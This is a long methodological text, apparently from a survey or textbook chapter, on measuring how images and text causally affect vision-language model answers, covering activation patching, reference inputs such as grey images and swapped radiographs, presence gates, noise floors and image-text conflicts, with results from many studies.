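A mediator can be too broad and carry more information than the researcher intends to test. Suppose a researcher copies a vector from a run on ripe bananas in a kitchen into a run on green bananas in a shop, and the score of "yellow" rises. The vector may have carried information about the kitchen as well as the colour, and the model may associate kitchens with ripe fruit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists copying correlated variables together among the main risks of activation patching. A mediator can also be too narrow, so that information reaches the answer by other paths.

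In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much defining a mediator too broadly can inflate the effect attributed to visual evidence. They studied models that can request an enlarged crop of the image before answering. For one model, DeepEyes, they tracked the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. This gap grew by an average of 0.412 after the model received the crop it requested, but it also grew by 0.359 when they substituted a crop from elsewhere in the image. The content of the requested crop therefore accounts for only the remaining 0.053. Treating the request and the crop as a single mediator would credit the visual evidence with the full 0.412, almost eight times as much.

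An intervention can have more than one version, and these can have different effects. For example, "remove the image" could mean deleting the image's tokens, which also shifts the position of every word after them, or replacing the image with a grey rectangle or another photograph.

The same ambiguity arises in the middle of a run. When Wang and colleagues replaced every crop with one from a random location, the accuracy of a model called Mini-o3 on a test of fine visual detail fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. This fall seems to reflect more than the model's reliance on what the crops contain, because the replacements also led to further requests. The model often wrote that a crop did not match its request and then requested another, and in 84.8% of runs it reached the limit on requests. Forcing an answer at that point recovered part of the loss, although accuracy stayed well below normal. Replacing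 one crop and reading the answer probabilities before the model can request another is a different intervention and measures a narrower effect.

A researcher can always compute Y(x, M(x₀)), but combining x with M(x₀) can put the model in a state that no real input produces, so the result may describe behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use. For example, suppose the stored vector encodes that the bananas are at the top left, but in the other photograph they are at the bottom right. Later layers may then pick up the colour of whatever is at the top left.

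Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that causal interventions often produce unnatural states. In their simplest case, the model's ordinary states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point at distance r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also found unnatural states with three popular intervention methods. Some are harmless, for example when the next layer's weights cancel the deviation. Others activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use, and can even produce the result the researcher expected.

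The software library *reward-lens* (2026) can check whether a patched activation is unusual for its component. It records the component's activations in unpatched runs, measures how far the patched activation lies from their mean relative to their usual spread, and by default flags distances above 2. That threshold would be too low for long vectors, because a vector of 1,024 entries drawn from a normal distribution typically lies about 32 from the mean on this measure. Setting the threshold from the distances seen in unpatched runs is safer.

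**Sampled answers.** A model's written answer can be random even when its logits are fixed for a given input. If it answers "yellow" with probability 0.6 and "green" with probability 0.4 for each of two photographs, the choice of photograph has no effect, but answers sampled independently for the two will differ 48% of the time. Wang and colleagues had a related problem when they divided the accuracy gain from cropping among groups of runs. For Qwen3-VL-4B, 2.0 of the 4.4 percentage points came from runs in which the crops added essentially no visual evidence or the model was already almost certain of the correct answer. They attribute such gains to comparing separate runs with and without the cropping tool.

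The simplest way to avoid sampling noise is to compare probabilities or logits instead of sampled answers. If only sampled answers are available, the researcher can average over many of them or use the same random numbers in both runs. Sharing random numbers reduces the noise, but how the software turns those numbers into words then affects the difference for a single pair of answers, though not the average difference.

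When the mediator is text that the model samples, such as a description of the photograph, M(x₀) is random, so one stored description is not enough. If the model samples the description and the answer with independent random numbers, cross-world independence holds by design for that input, and the researcher can average over many descriptions.

**The choice of inputs.** Asiaee recommends stating which inputs and interventions every average effect covers, because changing either changes the claim. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the content of a crop raised Qwen3-VL-8B's probability gap by 0.198 on average. The effect was about zero in the 64% of cases where the gap already exceeded 0.95, and 0.55 in the rest. On an easier set of questions, with 90% of cases already above 0.95, the same two effects would average 0.055.

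Asiaee uses a bound under which 738 randomly drawn cases are enough to estimate the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the researcher fixes the number of cases in advance rather than stopping as soon as the result looks favourable.

Some commercial models hide their activations. A researcher can still swap the banana photograph and see the answer change from "yellow" to "green", which shows that the image affected the answer but not which activations carried the effect. If the answer stays the same, two opposing internal effects may have cancelled out. Wang and colleagues could not extend their test of single crops to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because those models don't expose token probabilities or let researchers replace a crop during a run.

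### Effects in the model and causes in the world

Pneumonia can lead to both a shadow on a chest scan and the words "fever and cough" in the patient's report. Suppose the shadow and the words are both present or both absent in 90% of patients. A model that ignores the scan and diagnoses pneumonia whenever the report contains those words will then agree with the scan 90% of the time. So a strong correlation between the scan and the model's answers does not show that the model used the scan. Adjusting statistically for the report helps only if the scan and the report sometimes disagree and the analyst has captured everything in the report that affects the answer.

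Pairing one patient's scan with another patient's report breaks the correlation between them. If the answer follows the report whichever scan accompanies it, the scan has no effect on the answer in those cases. If swapping the scan changes the answer, the scan has an effect, but not necessarily through the shadow, since the answer might depend on a label that a hospital with many pneumonia patients prints on its scans.

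Neither result is evidence about what causes pneumonia. The disease causes the shadow, so erasing the shadow from the image could change the model's answer but would not affect the disease. Similarly, the activations that mediate the scan's effect on the answer are not a stage of the illness. A claim about how a treatment affects patients requires data on patients. If the claim concerns a natural direct or indirect effect, the conditions for a study of people apply again, usually including cross-world independence.

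## Choosing what replaces the image or the text

Suppose a model gives "green" a log-odds of 3 when it receives the photograph of green bananas, −1 when it receives a grey rectangle instead, and −4 when it receives a photograph of ripe bananas. The total effect of the green-banana photograph is 4 relative to the grey rectangle and 7 relative to the ripe bananas. The size of the image's effect therefore depends on which replacement the researcher chooses.

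The gap can be much wider in practice. *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek et al., 2026) asked twelve open models for the dimensions of objects in photographs, such as the height of a chair, and counted answers within 10% of the true size as correct. A single photograph doesn't determine an object's size, so a model has to rely partly on what it has learned about typical sizes. On a set of 10,482 questions, the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, was correct 43.6% of the time with the photograph, 30.3% with no image and 1.2% with a plain grey image. The photograph therefore improves accuracy by 13 percentage points compared with no image, but by 42 compared with the grey image.

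### No image, a blank image, silence

Leaving the image out shows what the model does with the text alone, which makes it the natural reference for measuring a language prior. However, Molmo-7B-D returned an empty answer to every question that came without an image, so Meivar and colleagues gave it a grey one. Other models answer as if they had received an image, and their accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt, which makes the prompt part of the reference. Frontier models in *MIRAGE* kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were simply missing, but accuracy dropped markedly when the prompt acknowledged that there was no image and asked for a guess.

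If the answer stays the same without the image, the model may still have used the image when it was present. It could have read "green" off the photograph in the run with the image and guessed "green" in the run without it. *Mirage Probes* therefore treats its comparison of the two runs as a proxy for image use.

A blank image, usually black or grey, keeps the layout of the prompt intact. It suits tests of whether an effect needs any visual detail. But a model can respond to the blankness itself, which is probably why Qwen3.5-397B did so badly with grey images. LLaVA-v1.6 answered without an image, but gave a usable number for only one of 331 questions when the image was grey. Molmo did better with grey images than with the photographs (28.1% against 21.4% on the larger set), so by this measure the photographs made its performance worse. Comparing Molmo's grey-image result with the other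 models' no-image results would mix two different effects.

Replacing sound with silence has the same problem as replacing an image with a blank one. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, had nine models write captions for video clips with sound. They then reran each model on its own caption with the sound replaced by silence, and measured the logits of the words that named a sound or its source. In both MiniCPM-o models, silence raised these logits, by averages of 0.3 to 3.0. Cascone and colleagues conclude that silence is not a neutral way to remove audio from these models, rather than that the original sound had lowered the logits of the words describing it.

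The choice of outcome may also have contributed. A word's raw logit can rise by the same amount as every other word's, which leaves its probability unchanged. When Cascone and colleagues obscured both sound and video, the median logit in MiniCPM-o 4.5 rose from about 107 to 129, which looks more like a general rise in logits than new support for the words. Subtracting a rival word's logit would remove such a shift.

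### Noise, averages and masks

An image of random pixels has plenty of detail but no objects, so it tests whether the model needs recognisable content. Photographs never look like this, so the encoder may produce vectors unlike any that the language model received in training. The answer may then change because the vectors are unusual rather than because the content is missing.

A researcher can replace the encoder's output instead of showing the encoder an odd picture. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) averaged the vectors at the image positions across 256 photographs and put that average at every image position. Even though the average vector is typical, the replacement as a whole is unusual because no photograph produces the same vector at every position.

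Covering part of the image tests where the useful information is. Meivar and colleagues covered everything except the object named in the question. For comparison, they left visible either a random rectangle of the same area or a different object from the scene. On 331 questions about cluttered scenes, Qwen3-VL-235B was correct 33.0% of the time with the right object visible, 17.0% with the random rectangle, 11.1% with the wrong object and 20.8% with no image. The model did worse with the wrong object than with no image, which suggests that it judged whatever object was visible, even when the question named another.

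Masking can understate what a model uses. If the peel and the stem both show that the bananas are unripe, covering only one of them may not change the model's answer. Meivar and colleagues chose questions about size partly because no single cue is enough to answer them. A mask can also reveal what it covers, since a grey patch cut along the outline of a banana still has the shape of a banana.

### Another photograph, or the same one edited

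Replacing the image with another from the dataset tests whether the answer depends on which of these images the model receives. The replacement is a normal input, which is an advantage over grey or noise images. But it may share the relevant property with the original. For example, replacing one photograph of green bananas with another would show no effect even if the model identified colour perfectly. The two images also differ in many ways, so a change in the answer does not show which difference mattered.

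Sometimes the question no longer makes sense for the replacement image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired questions with black images and with wrong images from the same domain, such as another chest radiograph. Two people judging the models' responses disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with wrong images and 13 of 140 with black images.

An edited image that differs in a single fact comes closest to answering what most people want to know, such as whether a diagnosis depends on the lesion. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, erased lesions with inpainting software, which fills a region to match its surroundings. Making the edit complete is difficult. Specialists who read 36 of the erased images without knowing which ones had been edited still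 found the lesion in 16. In reference images from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, the radiologist still found the lesion in 16 of 26. Edits also leave traces that a model might respond to.

### One set of features under three references

Batra and colleagues compared three of these references on the same model, PaliGemma 2. They studied features, which are directions in the model's activations that respond to a particular kind of content, in this case spatial relations, unsafe material or writing in the image (optical character recognition, OCR). For each feature, they took 300 samples, kept the text fixed and replaced the image with another from the same set, a grey image or random pixels. The table gives the change in average activation.

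| Features | Another image | Grey image | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Unsafe content | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| OCR | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

OCR features lose 36.8% of their activation when the original image is replaced with a grey one, but only 16.6% when it is replaced with another image from the same set. Batra and colleagues explain that another image from the set still contains some of what the feature tracks. For OCR features, the replacement often contains writing too. The 16.6% drop therefore measures how much the features depend on the particular image, while the 36.8% drop is closer to measuring how much they depend on any writing being present.

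The choice of reference also changes the ranking of the feature groups. When a grey image replaces the original, the features for unsafe content appear far more dependent on the image than the spatial features do, but using noise or another image reverses that order. Batra and colleagues write that blanking the image is always the most disruptive intervention, but their figures show a larger loss under noise for spatial features. All nine changes are negative, which supports the weaker claim that the image contributes something to every group. However, these are changes in activation and don't show how much the answers would change.

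### The presence gate

Many models first check whether they have a proper image. If not, they refuse, ask for another image or answer "No". This behaviour is a presence gate. It makes the answer depend on the image, sometimes completely, even if the model uses nothing about the image except that it is the right kind of picture.

In an invented example, a model receives a chest scan and the question "Is there pneumonia?" Its log-odds of "yes" are −4 for a grey image, 1 for a healthy patient's scan and 1.5 for a scan with pneumonia. Replacing the grey image with the pneumonia scan has an effect of 5.5 and raises the probability of "yes" from 2% to 82%, but replacing the healthy scan with it has an effect of only 0.5. The other 5 comes from showing the model any chest scan, even a healthy one. A researcher who used only the grey image would find a very large image effect, even though the model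 says "yes" to healthy and sick patients alike and is useless for diagnosis.

If a model checks only whether the image is a real scan, swapping in another real scan exposes this because both scans pass the check. The replacement has to be of the same kind as the original, and the question has to make sense for it but have a different correct answer. A photograph of a cat is unsuitable because, as Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, several models answer "No" or decline when a cat or random noise replaces the radiograph.

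Gurram and colleagues found a gate in all nine commercial models they tested, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini 4. When the researchers replaced 183 images of lesions with a grey image, no model reported a lesion. Every model asked for a better image, which the instructions allowed. When the researchers erased only the lesion from the same images, the models still reported it in 42.1% to 56.8% of cases. Testing with grey images alone would have suggested that the models' reports depended entirely on seeing the lesion.

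The gate doesn't account for all of the reports on erased images. The models reported a finding on only 9.0% to 30.9% of a separate set of real images without lesions, so on the erased images they were responding to more than the presence of a medical image. Some of the lesion-free images showed different body parts from the lesion images, which complicates the comparison. Incomplete erasure explains part of the difference, since the reporting rate was 64.6% where a specialist still saw the lesion, but it was still 43.3% on the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted. The surrounding tissue or the edit itself may have suggested a lesion.

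Developers can deliberately strengthen a gate through training. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. The rate at which the models answered as if they had valid evidence fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, and to zero for blank images. On MMStar, an outside benchmark, accuracy with the correct images stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. The image effect measured against a blank image would have grown considerably, even though the models had become no better at answering from images.

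### References for the text

Removing the question shows what the image alone leads the model to say. But without a question, most models describe the picture, so the score of "yellow" mainly reflects how likely a description is to begin with that word. Keeping an instruction such as "Answer with one colour" makes the two runs comparable but leaves part of the question in place. Niu and colleagues' branch model avoids this difficulty with a learned constant for the missing question, but an ordinary model has no such constant.

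Hiding a single word tests how much that word matters. A placeholder works well in models trained to fill in hidden words, but other models may treat it as a typo or comment on it. A more general word is usually safer. For example, Alzahrani and colleagues changed "parrot" to "animal".

Neutral prompts test whether a response comes from the image or from suggestive words in the prompt. Batra and colleagues replaced questions containing words like "left" and "above" with prompts such as "Describe how the items are arranged." About 60% of the candidate spatial features remained active. The test was lenient because a feature needed to respond to only one of five neutral prompts.

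Neutral wording can also change what counts as a correct answer. In the study by Gurram and colleagues, the models still reported 26.9% of erased polyps when the question mentioned polyps, and 52.4% when it asked about abnormalities in general. "Yes" may be correct for the general question if the image shows another abnormality. The two questions were also asked about different images, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

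A contradictory caption tests which input the model follows when the image and caption disagree. It has a larger effect than removing the caption would, because it withdraws support for one answer and adds support for another. The design by Liu and colleagues, with supporting, neutral and opposing notes, can separate these two effects. Suppose the score of "green" is 4 with a caption that says "green bananas", 2 with a neutral caption and −3 with one that says "yellow bananas". Of the total change of 7, 2 comes from losing the support and 5 from the contradiction. Reporting the 7 as the model's reliance on the original caption would overstate that reliance.

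### The noise floor

When an edit changes a model's answers, some of them would also have changed after an edit that should make no difference. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, so the 14.9% alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

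Their explanation is that no edit to a text changes only its target. Turning "he" into "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the tokens, and a model can be sensitive to both. In the previous section's terms, this is a consistency problem, because "change the gender" can mean many edits with different effects. The change caused by harmless edits is the noise floor, and only an effect above it is evidence about the target.

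The harmless edit should be about as large as the edit under study. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased one medical question more heavily, raising the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore matched each control paraphrase in size to the edit it was compared with. With this control, they repeated an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all of them for emotionally expressive language in the smaller of two models.

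Rerunning the same prompt several times also gives a floor, but usually one that is too low, because it measures the randomness of sampling but not the sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues tested 24 comparisons this way, and 14 exceeded the sampling noise, but 12 of those failed the paraphrase test.

To check that such a strict test can detect real effects, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the floor. The test could still miss a weaker effect, because the repeated medical study had only 100 patient descriptions and because a paraphrase sometimes alters the meaning, which raises the floor. A result below the floor therefore does not show that the model ignores gender.

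Counting changed answers also discards their direction. If a gender swap changes 15% of answers, all from "refer" to "don't refer", and paraphrases also change 15%, but equally in both directions, the rates match but only the swap has a systematic effect. Yang and colleagues found such an effect when they asked models whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. In the larger model, the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrases did, because most answers were too far from the borderline for that shift to change them.

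Yang and colleagues worked with text alone, but the same reasoning applies to images. The control edit used by Gurram and colleagues is a good example: they ran the same software on a lesion-free patch with the lesion's outline, so the lesion itself stayed visible. Their measure is

effect = share of erased images where the model denies the lesion − share of control-edited images where it denies the lesion

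If a model refers the case without deciding, that also counts as a denial. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and so does one that says "absent" whenever it detects an edit. The nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47, where 1 would mean perfect dependence on the lesion.

A floor is also useful when the expected effect is zero. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted spatial information into models' activations. With the original images, the effect was 0.156 in one model and 0.168 in another. With a blank image, it was within 0.04 of zero, inside the range of statistical noise for those models. Without that range, a reader could not tell whether the remaining effect came from the text or from noise.

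### A procedure

1. **Choose the reference from the question.** To find out whether the model reads the colour of the bananas, use a photograph of ripe bananas that is otherwise as similar as possible. To find out what the question alone would produce, leave the image out.
2. **Add a second reference with a different weakness.** A grey image goes well with the ripe bananas, since it cannot contain traces of an edit, and the ripe bananas cannot trigger a presence gate.
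3. **Measure the noise floor.** Use changes of similar size that leave the correct answer the same, such as other photographs of green bananas. For a small edit to the image, make an equally small edit elsewhere, and for a change to the question, use paraphrases of matched length.
4. **Report all three numbers**, along with the exact prompt and the number of refusals under each reference.

For the example at the start, the report might read: "The photograph raised the log-odds of 'green' by 7 compared with a photograph of ripe bananas and by 4 compared with a grey image. Replacing it with other photographs of green bananas changed the log-odds by 0.4 on average." Both effects are well above the floor of 0.4, and the model appears to use the colour. If the effects had been 0.3 against ripe bananas and 5 against grey, the first would have been below the floor and the second would most likely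 have reflected a presence gate.

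## Measuring how the answer changes when one input is swapped

To measure the total effect of an image, a researcher runs the model on the image and a question, replaces the image, and runs the model again on the same question. With v for the image, v\* for its replacement and q for the question, the effect is

Y(v, q) − Y(v\*, q)

where Y is an output such as the log-odds of "green". The effect belongs to one question. Swapping green bananas for ripe ones should matter a great deal to "What colour are the bananas?" and not at all to "How many bananas are there?"

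The reverse experiment keeps the image and changes the text. The total effect of the text for that image is Y(v, q) − Y(v, q\*). Changing the question usually changes the possible answers, so most experiments keep the question and change an accompanying caption or passage.

If the model answers only "yes" or "no", researchers usually report the share of answers that change. This share counts changes in both directions, whereas in an average effect they can cancel out.

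If a model writes out its reasoning, measuring the total effect requires it to write new reasoning after the swap. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) describes a test that deliberately keeps the old reasoning. The model reasons about one image, and the researchers then replace the image, add a prompt to check it again, and let the model continue. The written reasoning is a mediator held at its value from the first image. Comparing this run with one that has the same reasoning and prompt but the first image gives a natural direct effect, the part of the image's effect that bypasses the reasoning already written. That effect can be zero in a model that read the first image carefully and then relied on what it had written.

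### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs, most of them of the form "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" Five systems take both an image and text. Two language models received only the question, and a set of simple classifiers built on the medical image encoder RAD-DINO, one per finding, received only the image. The questions came from three sources:

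- 452 concern a finding that a radiologist had marked with a box, so the correct answer is always "yes".
- 1,400 concern 13 findings or, for normal scans, any acute abnormality. The correct answer is "yes" for 650 and "no" for 750.
- 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the scan. Most of these sentences contain a planted error.

For the 1,852 questions in the first two groups, the researchers replaced the radiograph with another patient's in two ways. In the same-label swap, the new patient has the same label for the finding in question. For example, one scan with pneumonia replaces another. In the opposite-label swap, a scan without pneumonia replaces one with pneumonia, so the correct answer reverses.

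The measures use only questions that the system answered correctly with the original scan. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of these answers that stay the same under the same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change under the opposite-label swap. The swap specificity premium (SSP) is the difference between the two rates of change:

SSP = OFR − (100% − UAR)

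Qwen3-VL-32B answered 1,150 of the questions correctly. The opposite-label swap flipped 48.4% of these answers, and the same-label swap changed 25.7%. Its SSP, the difference between these rates, is 22.7 percentage points.

The subtraction corrects for random answering. A system that tossed a coin for every scan would change half its answers under the opposite-label swap and half under the same-label swap, so its SSP would be zero. A system that always answered "yes" would also have an SSP of zero, because both rates would be zero.

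The SSP also measures how accurately a system reads the replacement scans. An answer is correct for the new scan if it flips under the opposite-label swap or stays the same under the same-label swap. Qwen3-VL-32B was therefore right about 48.4% of the opposite-label replacements and 74.3% of the same-label ones. The average is 61.35%, which is 11.35 points better than guessing, and the SSP is twice that margin.

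| System | Accuracy | Flip under opposite-label swap | Change under same-label swap | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifiers (image only) | 72.2% | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
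| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The image-only classifiers' accuracy is measured only on the 1,852 questions about findings. Gemma's SSP is calculated only from the questions Gemma answered under both swaps, so the SSP is slightly different from the gap between Gemma's two rates.

LLaVA-Med-7B received the radiograph but answered "yes" to every question, so neither swap changed its answers. Mistral-Small-4's answers did change when only the scan changed, and the models ran without random sampling, so the scan had some effect. But its answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed, and the confidence interval for its SSP includes zero. A test that only measured whether answers change with the image would have counted Mistral-Small-4 as using the radiograph. These results may not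 hold for the original releases, because the researchers ran a converted version of LLaVA-Med and a compressed version of Mistral-Small-4 and compared neither with the original.

An answer that did not flip did not necessarily come from the text. Qwen did not flip 51.6% of its answers, but the RAD-DINO classifiers, which read no text, did not flip 40.5% of their correct answers either. A system may fail to flip because it can't detect the difference between the two scans, or because the new scan's label is wrong (software extracted the labels from written reports). Flip rates also varied widely by medical finding. The four systems with a clearly positive SSP flipped between 66.7% and 91.6% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation, but three of them flipped only 2.3% to 5.7% of their correct answers about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

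A flip also doesn't show that the system detected the finding. The replacement scans match the originals only on the label, so they can differ in other diseases, tubes and pacemakers, and the view (the direction of the X-ray beam). The four systems' SSPs ranged from 22.7 to 41.8 on all the questions, but from 16.1 to 33.5 on the 680 questions where both replacements had the same view as the original. Some of the apparent sensitivity to the finding may therefore have been sensitivity to the view.

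The main result seems to hold beyond one hospital's images. On 1,380 questions from a second institution, the same systems followed the label, and Mistral-Small-4 and LLaVA-Med again did not.

### Accuracy without the scan, or with part of it covered

MedGemma-27B-text received no radiographs, yet its overall accuracy of 55.3% was higher than that of both Mistral-Small-4 and LLaVA-Med. It answered "yes" to nearly every question, so it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding is always present, 4.5 points above Gemma-4-26B. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100% on those questions. On questions that require the scan, MedGemma's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions) was 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4%.

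Replacing the scans with random noise or a photograph of a cat mostly showed the models' default answers. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B said "no" every time they answered a question about a finding, so the only correct answers they kept were those that were already "no", between 25.1% and 41.3% of the total. Given the cat, Gemma declined to answer 1,599 of the 1,852 questions about findings. The RAD-DINO classifiers, which cannot decline, reported the finding in 84.0% of cases. Accuracy in such a test depends on the mix of questions, because a model that always answers "no" when given the cat would score 0% if the finding is always present and 100% if it is always absent.

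The researchers also placed a black rectangle over the region that the radiologist had marked. This changed 17.5% of Qwen's correct answers, a share they call the causal grounding rate. A rectangle of the same size changed 9.8% when placed in a far corner and 13.5% when placed at a matching position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. The rate for the marked region was therefore 7.7 percentage points higher than for the far corner and 4.0 points higher than for the matching position. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of 120 marked regions, and one judged only 58 accurate and the other only 47.

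Two radiologists answered the same questions about 200 scans, half of which showed the finding. They were right in 86.0% and 82.0% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 73.0% for the systems. When a rectangle covered the marked region, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed between 20.5% and 27.7%. So a system that keeps its answer when the region is hidden may still be using the rest of the scan, as the radiologists did.

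Comparing models with doctors by accuracy can also be misleading. On a second set of 80 scans, all with the finding, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always saying "yes".

### Adding text that should make no difference

In the reverse experiment, the image stays the same and the text changes. *Moground* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds captions that do not contain the answer. One question is about the colour of a flag in a painting, and the caption discusses scenes from Greek mythology elsewhere in the picture. The caption should not affect the answer.

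To build the dataset, the researchers had a large model answer each candidate question with the image alone, the caption alone and both. They kept a question about the image only if the model was right with the image and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. They applied the reverse check to questions about the text. Together, the two checks removed 74.5% of the candidates.

They then scored each model only on questions it could answer from the image alone. Without this rule, a wrong answer with the caption present might just mean the model could not read the image. Adding the caption made 3.4% of these correct answers wrong for InternVL3-8B and 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Other text of the same length, such as shuffled words or another picture's caption, always did less damage, so prompt length alone does not explain the effect.

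The rule counts correct answers that the caption makes wrong but not wrong answers that it corrects, so the rate doesn't measure the overall fall in accuracy. The rule also gives each model a different set of questions. A model that gets many of its questions right by a narrow margin will probably get more of them wrong with the caption, which would help explain why models that were less accurate when given only one input were more easily distracted.

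Either input can distract a model from the other. On a harder set of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 2.8% of its correct answers about images when a caption was present and 0.7% of its correct answers about texts when an image was present. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 5.3% and 8.8%.

### When the image and the text support different answers

Conflict experiments give a model two sources that disagree, such as a photograph of green bananas with the caption "yellow bananas", and record which one its answer follows. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between the image and the supplied text, between the image and what the model learned in training (such as a blue strawberry), and between the supplied text and what the model learned. It warns that the three may involve different mechanisms, so a model that correctly describes a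 pictured strawberry as blue might still follow a caption that misdescribes the picture.

Models differ widely in how often they follow the image when the text contradicts it. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* introduces CLEVR-CONFLICT, a controlled set of images paired with contradictory statements. On this set, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%.

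Measuring the image's effect requires changing an input, and such a test changes none, so 9.2% is not the size of that effect. Suppose a photograph adds 3 to the log-odds of "green" against "yellow" and a caption subtracts 4. The total is −1, so the model answers "yellow". If every case were like this, the model would follow the image 0% of the time, even though the photograph has a large effect on the score.

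How often a model gives the image's answer also depends on the test. Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding on Request*, found that Qwen3.5-4B gave the image's answer in 70% of conflicts about simple properties such as shape and number, but in only 16% of conflicts about which object appears in an everyday scene.

Part of the explanation is how sure the model is of each source. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, made conflicts about coloured shapes in which they could vary the difficulty of each source. They could hide a red square among other shapes, for example, or replace "The square is blue" with a statement that it has the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. They first gave the model each source alone and measured the entropy of its answer, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when several are plausible. With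 H_t for the entropy from the text and H_v for the entropy from the image, relative uncertainty is

2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

If the entropy is 0.2 from the text and 0.6 from the image, the text's relative uncertainty is −1, meaning that the model is more certain about the text. In all six models tested, the probability of following the text fell steadily as the text's relative uncertainty rose. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, a later version of the work, reports the same trend with other measures of uncertainty.

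The models differed in their balance point, the relative uncertainty at which they follow each source half the time. A negative balance point indicates a preference for images, because the text must be easier than the image for the model to follow both equally often. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point. Qwen2-VL was better at reading these images, so the image was the easier source in more of the conflicts. How often a model follows the image therefore reflects both its ability to read the images and its preference for them.

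Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the two numerically. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages, in 36 combinations, and measured the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's. The evidence from the text, e_T, is the change in log-odds when the model receives the passage along with the question. It is a total effect with "no passage" as the reference. The evidence from the image, e_V, is the corresponding change for the image. They then predicted the result with both sources present:

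log-odds = prior + β_T e_T + β_V e_V

The prior is the log-odds from the question alone, and the two weights β are the same for every example in a dataset. This rule explained 69% to 86% of the variation in four models, on combinations of damage that the researchers had not used to fit the weights. Adding an interaction term barely improved the fit.

On undamaged inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, probably because the passage states its answer while the model has to work out the answer from the image. For Qwen3.5-4B on one set of real-world scenes, the ratio was 2.88. The model gave text evidence 0.675 times the weight of image evidence, so the text still contributed almost twice as much as the image (2.88 × 0.675 = 1.94). A model can therefore follow the text in most conflicts even if it gives more weight to image evidence.

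How much damaging a source shifts a model's preference between sources depends on the task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) paired a picture of one arithmetic problem with the text of another, then blurred the picture or garbled the text. Damaging the text shifted the preference of five of six models more than damaging the picture did. When a chart contradicted a written report, damaging the chart shifted all six models more than damaging the report did. The frontier model GPT-5.6-Luna showed the same reversal in its written answers. Blur and garbled letters are hard to match in severity, but the reversal remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy.

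### From conflicting inputs to agreeing ones

In ordinary use, captions mostly agree with their images, and there are several reasons to doubt that results from conflicts apply there.

A conflict between image and text may trigger computation that would not otherwise occur. In the causal tests of *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, feed-forward layers enforced language priors only when conflicting text had activated them. A layer that appears to suppress the image during a conflict may therefore not suppress it when the caption is correct.

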